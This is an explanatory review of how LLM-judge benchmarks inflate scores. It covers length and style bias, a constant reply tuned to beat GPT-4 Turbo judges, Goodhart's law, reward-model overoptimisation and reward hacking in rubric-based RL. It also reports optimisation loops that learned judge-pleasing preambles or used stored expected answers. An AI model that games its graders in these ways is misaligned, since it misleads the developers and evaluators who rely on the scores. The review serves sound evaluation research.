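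Some of the 14.3 points that GPT-4 Turbo gained with longer answers could reflect detail that a reader would want. AlpacaEval's designers did not originally correct for length because people in their data also preferred longer answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* finds that length affects the judge through the amount of information in a response, not through its correctness or trustworthiness. Blind assessors would have to grade the longer answers to establish how much of the gain reflects useful detail, and Dubois and colleagues report no such grades. Their correction removes credit for both useful detail and padding.

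Correcting for length seems to remove more bias than real differences in quality. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement had a p-value of 0.07 and Arena's voters may also prefer long answers. The leaderboard changed a good deal. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the reference model's, climbed 20 places, while a tuned Mistral model with answers 28% longer than the reference model's dropped eight. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers, which their developers could have done unintentionally.

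Developers can also exploit a length correction. If a system cuts its weak answers to a few characters, the regression can attribute their losses to length and discount them. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%. They added a penalty that makes the regression attribute poor results to the model term first, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

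### Formatting and tone

Li and colleagues extended the idea to formatting. Their style control for Arena-Hard-Auto adjusts for an answer's length and how densely it uses headers, bold text and lists. They tested it by giving Llama-3.1-70B several style instructions. Asking for detailed answers raised the model's score from 44.5 to 53.5 without style control, but with it the detailed answers scored 39.8, below the 41.7 for ordinary answers.

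Asking for more markdown, the markup that produces headers and bold text, barely changed the uncontrolled score (44.9) but lowered the controlled one from 41.7 to 34.9. Either the control penalizes formatting too heavily, or the formatted answers had worse content and their appearance made up for it in the uncontrolled score. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the controlled scores through length or markdown. That is a strong claim to base on a handful of prompts, none of which a developer had tuned against the control. The control also doesn't adjust for other qualities, such as tone.

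Tone turns out to matter a lot. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, rewrote Arena-Hard-Auto's template so that the judge gave its preference on five criteria as well as an overall one. They then correlated the scores on each criterion with the overall scores, across a set of models that were mostly versions of Llama-3-8B. The averages for four judges, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were:

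| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The correlation can't establish that the judge bases its verdicts almost entirely on style, since the judge may give an answer good marks for style because it already favors that answer. Correctness also has a high correlation, as expected if the better models are better at most things.

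Feuer and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing because it changes the answers. They made four altered sets of their top-scoring model's answers. GPT-4o-mini rewrote three of them to be bland and repetitive, as short as possible, or sarcastic, with instructions to leave the factual claims alone. For the fourth, the researchers changed one important fact in each answer by hand. Blandness lowered the model's score by 8%, wrong facts by 13%, brevity by 63% and sarcasm by 96%, so a developer trying to raise the score would have more reason to fix a sarcastic tone than factual errors.

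The judge in this experiment was GPT-4o-mini, chosen for its low cost, and it may have missed many of the errors rather than noticed and forgiven them. GPT-4 had similar trouble on MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues found that on ten math questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, but only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. The difference between missing and forgiving an error matters little to a developer, but it matters to an evaluator because a reference solution or nugget list can help the judge catch errors it would otherwise overlook.

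Feuer and colleagues also compared judge scores with tests with fixed correct answers. A second stage of training, on examples of preferred and rejected answers, raised one model's Arena-Hard-Auto score from 18.0 to 40.8. Its world-knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8, its instruction-following score rose by less than the margin of error, and its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9. The safety gain is hardly enough to explain a judge score that more than doubled.

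Those tests don't measure how clear or pleasant an answer is, though, and a chat assistant's answers should be both. Fine-tuning on about 3,000 conversations raised a small LLaMA model from 2.74 to 5.95 on MT-Bench but only from 35.2 to 37.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Zheng and colleagues describe this as the model learning a style that GPT-4 prefers. But the original LLaMA had no training as a chat assistant, and people asking it questions would surely notice the improvement. Feuer and colleagues studied only Arena-Hard-Auto and caution against applying their results to every benchmark with an LLM judge.

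### One reply to every question

When a judge rewards length or style, readers might also prefer some of the answers it favors. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind MT-Bench) removed that possibility by using a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every question.

The team knew the benchmarks' templates and could query the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, as any paying customer could. They had no access to the judge's internal workings. They also treated the test questions as secret, and prepared the reply using a different, public set of instructions. The table compares its scores with the best on each leaderboard before October 2024:

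| Benchmark | Fixed reply | Best listed model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% verified, 78.5% unverified |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench (first replies only for the fixed reply) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Score inflation is usually hard to calculate because someone has to judge how much the answers improved. That judgment is unnecessary for the constant reply, which is worthless to anyone who asked a question. Its whole win rate on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto is therefore inflation. On MT-Bench, where the lowest grade is 1, the inflation is 8.55 points.

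Correcting for length increased the inflation. The constant reply's win rate on AlpacaEval was 76.9% before the correction and almost ten points higher after it, because the reply is short. The corrected benchmark had a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, but that figure came from models whose replies addressed the questions, so it was no safeguard against a system that ignored them. Keeping the questions secret didn't prevent the inflation either.

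Zheng and colleagues first tried simply telling the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, that their replies were good, but those replies had win rates below 1%. To get the high scores, they needed to know the template and have repeated access to the judge.

This is a worst case and is weak evidence of how much inflation to expect from ordinary developers. Anyone who read the submitted answers would notice that they were all the same. Zheng and colleagues warn that a cheat could use a language model to write less conspicuous replies, but they present their own experiments as mainly a proof of concept.

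### Whether newer judges resist

Most of these results come from GPT-4 models released in 2023 and 2024. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five somewhat newer judges, though none is among the strongest models today. He gave them pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it chose markdown minus the share in which it chose plain prose. A judge that picked markdown in 80% of pairs, plain prose in 4% and a tie in the rest would score 0.76. He did the same with pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long but was meant to add no facts.

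| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Two human annotators who read 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This gap suggests that most of these judges favor formatting more than readers do, though its size is uncertain with only two annotators. Telling the judge to reason step by step reduced Claude's preference from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but much of the preference remained.

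These pairs differ only in form, so they show how a judge chooses between answers with the same content. Formatting should matter less when one answer is clearly better. All five judges usually preferred a complete answer to one that Soumik cut to about 40% of its length. Formatting is therefore most likely to change the order of systems that rank close together.

Soumik also concludes that judges no longer favor whichever answer comes first, but he tested this with identical answers. In 2023, the MT-Bench team found that judges already called identical answers a tie but were inconsistent when the answers were merely similar, so his test can't show that newer judges have improved.

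Llama 3.3-70B, which had the strongest preference for length, was also the judge in the Crucible experiments. There it answered yes/no questions about single sentences, so the length of a report was less likely to affect its answers than if it had graded the whole report at once. *Deep Research (2025)*, a survey of systems that research a topic and write long reports, still lists judges' preferences for length and particular writing styles as open challenges.

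The evidence on replies with no content is less direct, because it comes from judges deciding whether an answer was correct, as they would when rewarding a model during training, rather than choosing the better of two chat answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge (2025)*, GPT-4o accepted some near-empty replies as correct up to 35% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 was also susceptible. A judge trained to reject such replies accepted them far less often.

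Resubmitting the 2024 reply wouldn't be enough to test whether a current judge resists the null model. Zheng and colleagues tuned that reply to GPT-4 Turbo, so a low score from another judge could just mean that the reply needed retuning.

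## Goodhart's law when a system is optimised against a judge

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Judge scores likewise track quality reasonably well among systems whose developers ignored the judge, but less well once developers optimise for the score.

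Goodhart's law covers cases with very different outcomes. Sorting passages by UMBRELA's grades improved the lists for readers but also inflated the lists' scores. Giving the same reply to every chat question scored well, even though the reply was useless.

### Four mechanisms and the cases they fit

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who has a goal but can act only on a metric. In a benchmark, the evaluator is the regulator, quality is the goal and the judge's score is the metric. The paper distinguishes four ways that optimising the metric can weaken its relation to the goal.

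Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect metric, because selecting the highest scores also selects the most favourable errors. Sorting by UMBRELA's grades is the closest case, since the top-ranked passages are partly good and partly overrated. The match is imperfect because the simplest model treats errors as random noise, whereas an LLM judge makes some errors consistently. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz et al.) also classifies this case as circularity and reserves Goodhart's law for leaked test data, systems trained for the test and deliberate manipulation.

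In extremal Goodhart, the metric tracks the goal in the usual range but not outside it. AlpacaEval's length-corrected ranking agreed closely with Chatbot Arena's for ordinary models, but a system that gives the same reply to every prompt is far outside that range. Auto-ARGUE's failure to distinguish the eight citation-filtered Crucible runs looks similar, since all eight were near the top of its scale. This is a weaker example, though, because ordinary noise would also scramble the order of runs with such close scores.

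Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the metric without advancing the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades instead of teaching them. A report usually covers many gold nuggets because the system worked out what mattered about the topic. Crucible had the gold list, so it covered the nuggets without working that out. Crucible fits this type imperfectly too, because its sentences did answer the listed questions. Readers may therefore have benefited from some of the gain.

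Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. The constant reply is the clearest case, since researchers designed it to fool the judge, but it is also extremal. The categories overlap because "regressional", "extremal" and "causal" describe how a metric fails, while "adversarial" describes who makes it fail. Manheim and Garrabrant include "cobra effects" in this category, after the story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. A leaderboard similarly rewards scores, so even an honest developer who tunes a system to rank higher could count as adversarial.

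*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category seems too broad to be useful and that regressional effects don't seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections seem fair here. For a benchmark, it matters more whether a developer can only select among ordinary answers or can also produce answers that the judge overrates.

### Picking the best of 100 answers

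Selection alone is enough to inflate a score. Suppose that

judge score = quality + error,

where quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. A system writes 100 answers to a question and submits the one with the highest judge score.

Variances of independent quantities add, so the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winning score averages √2 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Quality and error have the same distribution and equal weight in the sum, so each accounts for half of the winning score on average, about 1.77.

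An answer picked at random has an expected score and quality of 0. The judge therefore reports a gain of 3.55, the reader gets 1.77, and the other 1.77 is score inflation. The same calculation for other numbers of answers gives:

| Answers to choose from | Judge score | Quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

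Score inflation and quality both increase with every row. A developer who does this helps readers, but by less than the score suggests.

The even split depends on the equal variances. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that quality's share of the expected gain is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). If the error has twice the standard deviation of quality, that share is 1/5. The best of 100 answers then scores 5.61 on average, of which 1.12 is quality.

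*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to beat, because an evaluator can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score. In the example with equal variances, the evaluator would halve the score. Discounting corrects the estimate but doesn't help the developer choose a better answer, and the evaluator needs human grades to know the right discount.

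### How quality can stall or fall

In this model, stricter selection alone never lowers quality, but quality can stall or fall if a developer can increase the judge's error directly. Suppose that rewording an answer adds 1 to the judge's error and lowers quality by 0.2. The score rises by 0.8 even though the answer is worse. Selecting among ordinary answers will seldom turn up many such changes at once, but a developer with evaluation access can run the judge on different wordings and keep whatever scores higher. The constant reply was an extreme example of this.

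Selection alone can also lower quality if the judge makes rare but very large errors. Suppose the judge adds 10 points to one answer in 100, regardless of its quality. The top-scored of 10 answers then has an expected quality of 0.99, slightly less than before. With 100 answers, the expected quality of the top-scored one falls to 0.77, because there is a 63% chance that at least one answer got the bonus, and an answer with the bonus is almost always selected.

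El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when further optimisation of a measure does nothing for the true goal, and strong when it harms that goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the measure's error. The strong form is more likely when the tail is long, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare.

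### Fitted curves from reward models

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall before LLM judges were common. They studied reward models, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. Developers then use the reward model's score to improve a language model.

Collecting enough human choices would have been expensive, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised against a smaller model's score and tracked the gold score.

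They did this with best-of-n selection, as in the example above, and with reinforcement learning (RL), in which training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell. These curves fit it well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 100 answers gives d = 1.90. The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the gains fade.

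The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of their tests up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less. A larger model wrote better answers from the start but showed nearly the same gap between the two scores.

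Gao and colleagues attribute the falling part of these curves mainly to extremal Goodhart. As optimisation continues, the answers look less and less like those the reward model was trained on. They give the example of a reward model that learns that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length when it no longer helps. Random error of the kind in the best-of-100 example can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial effects, because they thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to manipulate the reward model, and they warned that the curves might not hold for stronger systems.

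The main weakness is that the gold standard was itself a reward model. If it shared errors with the smaller reward models, the results would not show the gap between the gold score and human opinion. The shape of the curves is therefore better evidence about LLM judges than any particular number.

### Choosing among a few answers with newer judges

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied the case closest to the best-of-100 example. He used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, each with four answers from Llama models. Every answer had a reference score from an earlier project. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 100, and he picked the highest-graded answer for each prompt.

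The grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. But the choices captured only 21.0% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought over random choice. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get worse answers from every model, and a judge that grades those answers lower will agree more with the reference scores without being any better at choosing among four answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different grades, so two thirds of the pairs were tied.

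Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on about 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The two columns are nearly the same, as the model with independent normal errors predicts. In the best-of-100 example, the correlation between score and quality is 1/√2, or 0.71, and the chosen answer's quality of 1.77 is 71% of the 2.51 that perfect selection would reach. So the model seems to describe a single round of selection fairly well, at least when the answers were not written for the judge.

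Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, rather than grade each one separately, raised the captured share from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs, including 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. In a stricter test with four answers and all costs counted, comparing every pair did worse than grading.

The reference scores are only proxies for quality, as Landesberg acknowledges, so these percentages may not match what readers would prefer. He also left out repeated optimisation, the condition in which Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

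### Loops that rewrite their own prompts

Repeated optimisation no longer requires training a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes several months of running systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions. Each system kept a rewrite if the measured score didn't drop. The systems reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance and rated code.

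In one compliance task, a judge decided whether the system's explanation of a problem matched a human reviewer's. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% when the rewriting model added a standard preamble full of terms that made the judge more likely to pass an explanation. Wahi reports that the system became no more precise at finding problems, so the whole gain was inflation. The rewriting model found these terms through repeated attempts, using only the judge's verdicts, much as the designers of the constant reply did.

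Other failures came from exposed answers and bad data rather than the judge's preferences. Some systems came across stored copies of the expected answers and scored 100% on a set of 47 cases. Without access to those files, one of them scored 68.1%. In another case, a data error marked a faulty contract as compliant, so following the correct rules about tax clauses counted as a mistake, and the optimisation loop deleted those rules from the instructions.

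This is a field report by one person, with 9 to 100 cases per task and figures from single runs, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often. Some loops also seemed to work. On the largest task, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, so the new instructions probably didn't just overfit to particular cases. But an LLM judge scored both sets, so instructions that suited the judge would also have raised both pass rates.

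### Training a model on a rubric

RL puts far more pressure on a judge because training changes the model itself over hundreds of steps. In mathematics, a program can reward the model for a correct final answer. For open-ended questions, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each question. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. An answer that meets the first two of three criteria weighted 3, 2 and 1 earns a reward of 5/6. Nugget recall with vital and okay nuggets is calculated in nearly the same way.

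Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the training judge's score with an outside assessment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76% to 83% of criteria, or GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%. The panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) played no part in training.

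Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

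Part of the rise under GPT-4o-mini may reflect that the model had stopped improving. Once that happens, most of a model's new credits come from small random changes in its answers, and more of those credits are mistakes. But a separate test suggests that quality did fall. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 and later lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end, at 0.316.

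The false credits fell into three groups of similar size:

- The answer met only part of a criterion that had several parts.
- The answer only implied something the criterion required it to state.
- The answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

Crucible's sentence about glyphosate got its credit in the second way. Both training judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the other. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in false credits as the 7-billion-parameter model, in line with Gao and colleagues' findings.

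### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A better judge didn't fully solve the problem. The three-model panel compared the medical model's answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The same panel gave both verdicts, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal.

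On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. It wrote longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this pattern. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. It's much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than every way it could be misleading or bloated.

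This explanation fits the numbers, but the team didn't test it by retraining the model with a different balance of criteria, and they trained only one model per setting. All the assessors were language models. In the comparison without the rubric, the panel was asked explicitly about conciseness and relevance, which may have made it harsher on long answers than a patient or doctor would be.

A RAG system trained on nugget recall would have the same incentive to write longer reports, because adding text never lowers recall. ARGUE's precision score would penalise unsupported claims but not harmless filler.

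### Better rubrics and changing rubrics

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to errors in scoring the best answers. In its analysis, training multiplies the probability of an answer with reward u by a factor proportional to e^(u/β). Here u runs from 0 to 1, and β, which is not the coefficient in the curves above, sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. With β = 0.1, the factor for an answer with a reward of 1 is e^5, or about 148, times the factor for one with a reward of 0.5. Scoring errors among the best answers can therefore ruin the result, even though errors among poor answers matter little.

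GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics by comparing two strong answers to the same question and adding criteria that captured the difference, then repeating this with other strong answers. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.300 on HealthBench when trained with the original medical rubrics and 0.351 when trained with the refined ones. In longer training runs, the original rubrics led to an early peak and a rapid decline, while the refined ones delayed the decline until much later.

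GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the head-to-head comparisons in this experiment, so those results are circular. HealthBench is more independent because physicians wrote its criteria. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76% of its weight also goes to things an answer should contain, so it may reward some of the same padding.

Zhang and colleagues finished refining their rubrics before training began. *DR Tulu* (2025) keeps changing them during training, for a system that researches questions and writes cited answers. It does this because a model develops new habits as it trains, and nobody can write criteria for faults that haven't appeared yet. Updated criteria can penalise a new trick before it spreads and distinguish between answers that all satisfy the old list.

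Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of a similar approach on reward models. If developers split training into k equal stages and retrain the reward model on fresh feedback between stages, the final gold score rises by β · d · log k. With β = 0.2, d = 2.5 and four stages, the gain is 0.69. Gao and colleagues didn't test the calculation's assumption that the coefficients stay the same at each stage. The calculation also implies that fresh feedback helps only with the β term, the extremal part, and not with ordinary noise, which inflates the score at every stage.

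The feedback in that calculation comes from the gold standard. When a language model writes the new criteria, its blind spots may carry over from one version to the next. Mahmoud and colleagues list changing the rubric during training as a next step but did not try it, so their results don't show whether it would have prevented the loss of quality.

### When detailed criteria teach real quality

Many researchers who train models on rubrics see them as a way to teach quality, and they have a reasonable case. A list of specific criteria gives a model more information than a single overall grade, and a criterion such as naming the right diagnosis is hard to satisfy without giving a better answer. Zhang and colleagues cite *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) as evidence that the method works in science and health. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one study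 in which combining rubrics with checkable answers worked better than either alone. In another, rubrics penalised faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would have missed.

Training on a rubric need not produce padding. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on about 80% of a set of 402 prompts with complex instructions, each with about seven expert-curated criteria. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined. On the 81 held-out prompts, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, while answers became 33% shorter. A check with a second judge pointed in the same direction, but it also used newly generated answers, so *Autorubric* treats it as inconclusive.

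The type of task may explain much of the contrast with the medical experiment. When a user gives explicit instructions, a rubric can cover most of what the user wants, so meeting the criteria is close to completing the task. A medical question doesn't come with a list of instructions, and a good answer also has to leave out false or irrelevant material, which a rubric made up mostly of required facts does little to reward.

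Training on a rubric is therefore most likely to improve answers when the criteria cover faults as well as contents, the judge applies them accurately, and developers stop before quality declines. Inflation is more likely with a cheap judge, criteria that only ask for more content, and long training. Developers can't tell from the training score which situation they are in. In all four of the main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training score was at or near its highest at the end of training, including the two runs in which the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

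## Measuring how much of a gain is inflation

Measuring score inflation takes two versions of the same system, one with access to the judge criteria and one without, and human assessors who grade both without knowing which is which. Then:

inflation = (gain under the judge) − (gain under blind human assessment)

inflated share = inflation / (gain under the judge)

These formulas summarise comparisons that researchers already make; they don't come from any one paper. Both gains have to be on the same scale, and ideally different graders apply the same measure to the same answers.

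Suppose a request has 12 gold nuggets. Without access, the system covers 6 of them according to both the judge and the assessors. With access, the judge counts 9 and the assessors count 7. Recall rises by 3/12 under the judge and by 1/12 under the assessors. Inflation is therefore 2/12, or about 0.17, which is two thirds of the gain measured by the judge.

If the assessors' count had fallen to 5, the inflated share would be 4/3, because the answers got worse while the score rose. The share is useless when the judge's gain is close to zero or negative. For example, with all its filters on, Crucible lost 0.011 in nugget coverage under Auto-ARGUE on RAGTIME but gained 0.013 under the assessors. The second formula gives an inflated share of more than 200%, although the judge understated the change.

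Human grades are often missing from this comparison. *Beyond Relevance* (2026), a study of how search quality affects RAG answers, describes Auto-ARGUE's circularity as standard in report evaluation because human annotation at scale is infeasible. That is a fair reason not to grade every experiment by hand, but estimating inflation only requires human grades for two versions of one system on perhaps a few dozen requests.

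### Leniency towards every system

LLM judges often grade too generously, even when nobody is trying to influence their grades. Yu and colleagues tested four small open models, of about 3 to 8 billion parameters, on passages from TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. On a four-grade scale, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the human assessors did, and only 5% to 12% lower. Their grades averaged 0.46 to 0.90 points higher than the assessors'. Most of the errors were mild, such as a 1 or 2 for a passage the assessors graded 0. Larger judges may well be stricter.

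This generosity doesn't affect a comparison of two versions if it is constant. Suppose the judge always credits one nugget too many, so that it counts 7 without access and 10 with access, while the assessors count 6 and 7. The judge's gain is still 3, the assessors' gain is still 1, and inflation is still 2. Inflation also equals the gap between judge and assessors with access, minus the gap without access. Any constant leniency is in both gaps, so it cancels.

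Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) rely on the same argument in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to questions from a different benchmark. In the main medical run, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to as much as 44. If Claude stands in for human assessors, up to 15 points of that gap are inflation that developed during training. The initial 29 points could simply reflect GPT-4o-mini being a more lenient judge than Claude.

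A fixed bias in either judge can't make one curve fall while the other rises, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a bias that changes during training could. They therefore also examined which criteria the judges disagreed on. In almost all the disagreements, GPT-4o-mini gave credit and Claude did not.

Leniency also fails to cancel if it grows with the score. Suppose the judge counts 1.5 nuggets for every one the assessors count. It then scores a real improvement from 4 to 6 nuggets as one from 6 to 9, and a third of the measured gain looks like inflation. An evaluator can check for this by comparing judge and human scores across ordinary systems of varying quality. If the judge's scores are consistently more spread out, the evaluator should rescale them before subtracting.

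A change to the system can also make the judge more lenient. When Yu and colleagues had another model shorten passages without changing their meaning, the judges' grades fell. Expanding passages tended to raise grades that had started low. A search system that learns to return longer passages could therefore gain points for length alone, which counts as inflation whether or not the developer intended it.

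### Wrapping a probe around existing systems

A subversion probe is the most direct way to produce a version of a system with access to the judge's criteria or nugget list. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz et al.) describes it as a wrapper that can go around any RAG pipeline and reorder, filter or rewrite its output to suit the judge. A track with 50 submitted runs yields 50 pairs, each made up of the same run with and without the wrapper.

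Wrapping today's systems also lets evaluators imitate next year's, which will probably contain more judge-like components. If human scores rise along with the judge's, developers should keep the wrapper. If only the judge's scores rise, the evaluators have found a weakness and can rerun the probe after trying to fix it.

A probe can't show how many developers exploit the weakness, and it can't rule out a better attack. Zheng and colleagues' first constant replies almost never won, and an evaluator who had stopped there might have declared the benchmark safe.

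The amount of new human grading needed depends on what the wrapper changes. Clarke and Dietz only reordered passages, so they could score the new lists with the track's existing human labels. Crucible writes different sentences in each version, so assessors have to grade both from scratch.

### What a rank correlation can miss

The usual test compares Kendall's tau before and after a probe. This shows whether access to the judge's criteria or nugget list changes the order of the leaderboard, but it doesn't measure inflation, because tau depends only on that order.

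Tau is also poor at detecting a single inflated run. UMBRELA ranked Waterloo's uwc1 5th and the assessors ranked it 28th, which reverses its order with 23 other runs. But 75 runs form 2,775 pairs, so tau would still have been 0.98 if the two rankings had matched on every other pair.

The top ranks need a separate check. Clarke and Dietz selected the best runs by human score, but an evaluator who wants to replace human assessment won't have those scores. *DoGMaTiQ* instead kept the run each team marked as its highest priority. It also reports a weighted tau, which gives more weight to disagreements near the top. Claude's nuggets scored 0.383 on weighted tau and Llama's scored 0.287 against the fully manual RAGTIME ranking, although the two tied on plain tau.

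### Counting false credits

Labels for individual nuggets can show where inflation comes from. For any report, the judge's count minus the assessors' count equals the number of nuggets the judge wrongly credits minus the number it misses. In the example with 12 nuggets, false credits rise from 0 to 2 while misses stay at 0, so the false credits account for all of the inflation.

An agreement measure such as Cohen's kappa doesn't separate false credits from missed ones. A judge that wrongly credits two nuggets and misses two others gets the total right despite four disagreements, while a judge that wrongly credits four has just as many disagreements but scores the report four too high. It's better to report the two error rates separately, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for their candidate training judges. On science criteria, GPT-4o-mini gave credit against the panel's majority 19.8% of the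 time and withheld it against the majority 4.4% of the time. They measured this on answers from the model before training, so the rates describe the judge's leniency rather than any inflation.

Their exploitation rate, the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject, is the published measure closest to the inflated share. The two can differ because the exploitation rate leaves out credits that an answer loses. Suppose the judge's count rises from 6 to 9 nuggets because it adds four credits and drops one. The assessors accept two of the four and agree that the dropped nugget is gone, so their count rises from 6 to 7. The exploitation rate is then 2/4, or 50%, while the inflated share is still two thirds.

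Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because a credit counts as legitimate if even one panel member accepts it. They also found that the panel's language models agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. This supports using the panel where people are unavailable, but the comparison didn't cover errors that training might teach a model to exploit.

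### Asking a second judge

A judge from another model family is much cheaper than a group of assessors, and it can detect inflation that depends on the first judge's peculiarities, but not inflation that depends on traits the two judges share. Suppose the first judge's count goes from 6 to 9, the second judge's from 6 to 8, and the assessors' from 6 to 7. Comparing the two judges would give an inflated share of one third, but the true share is two thirds.

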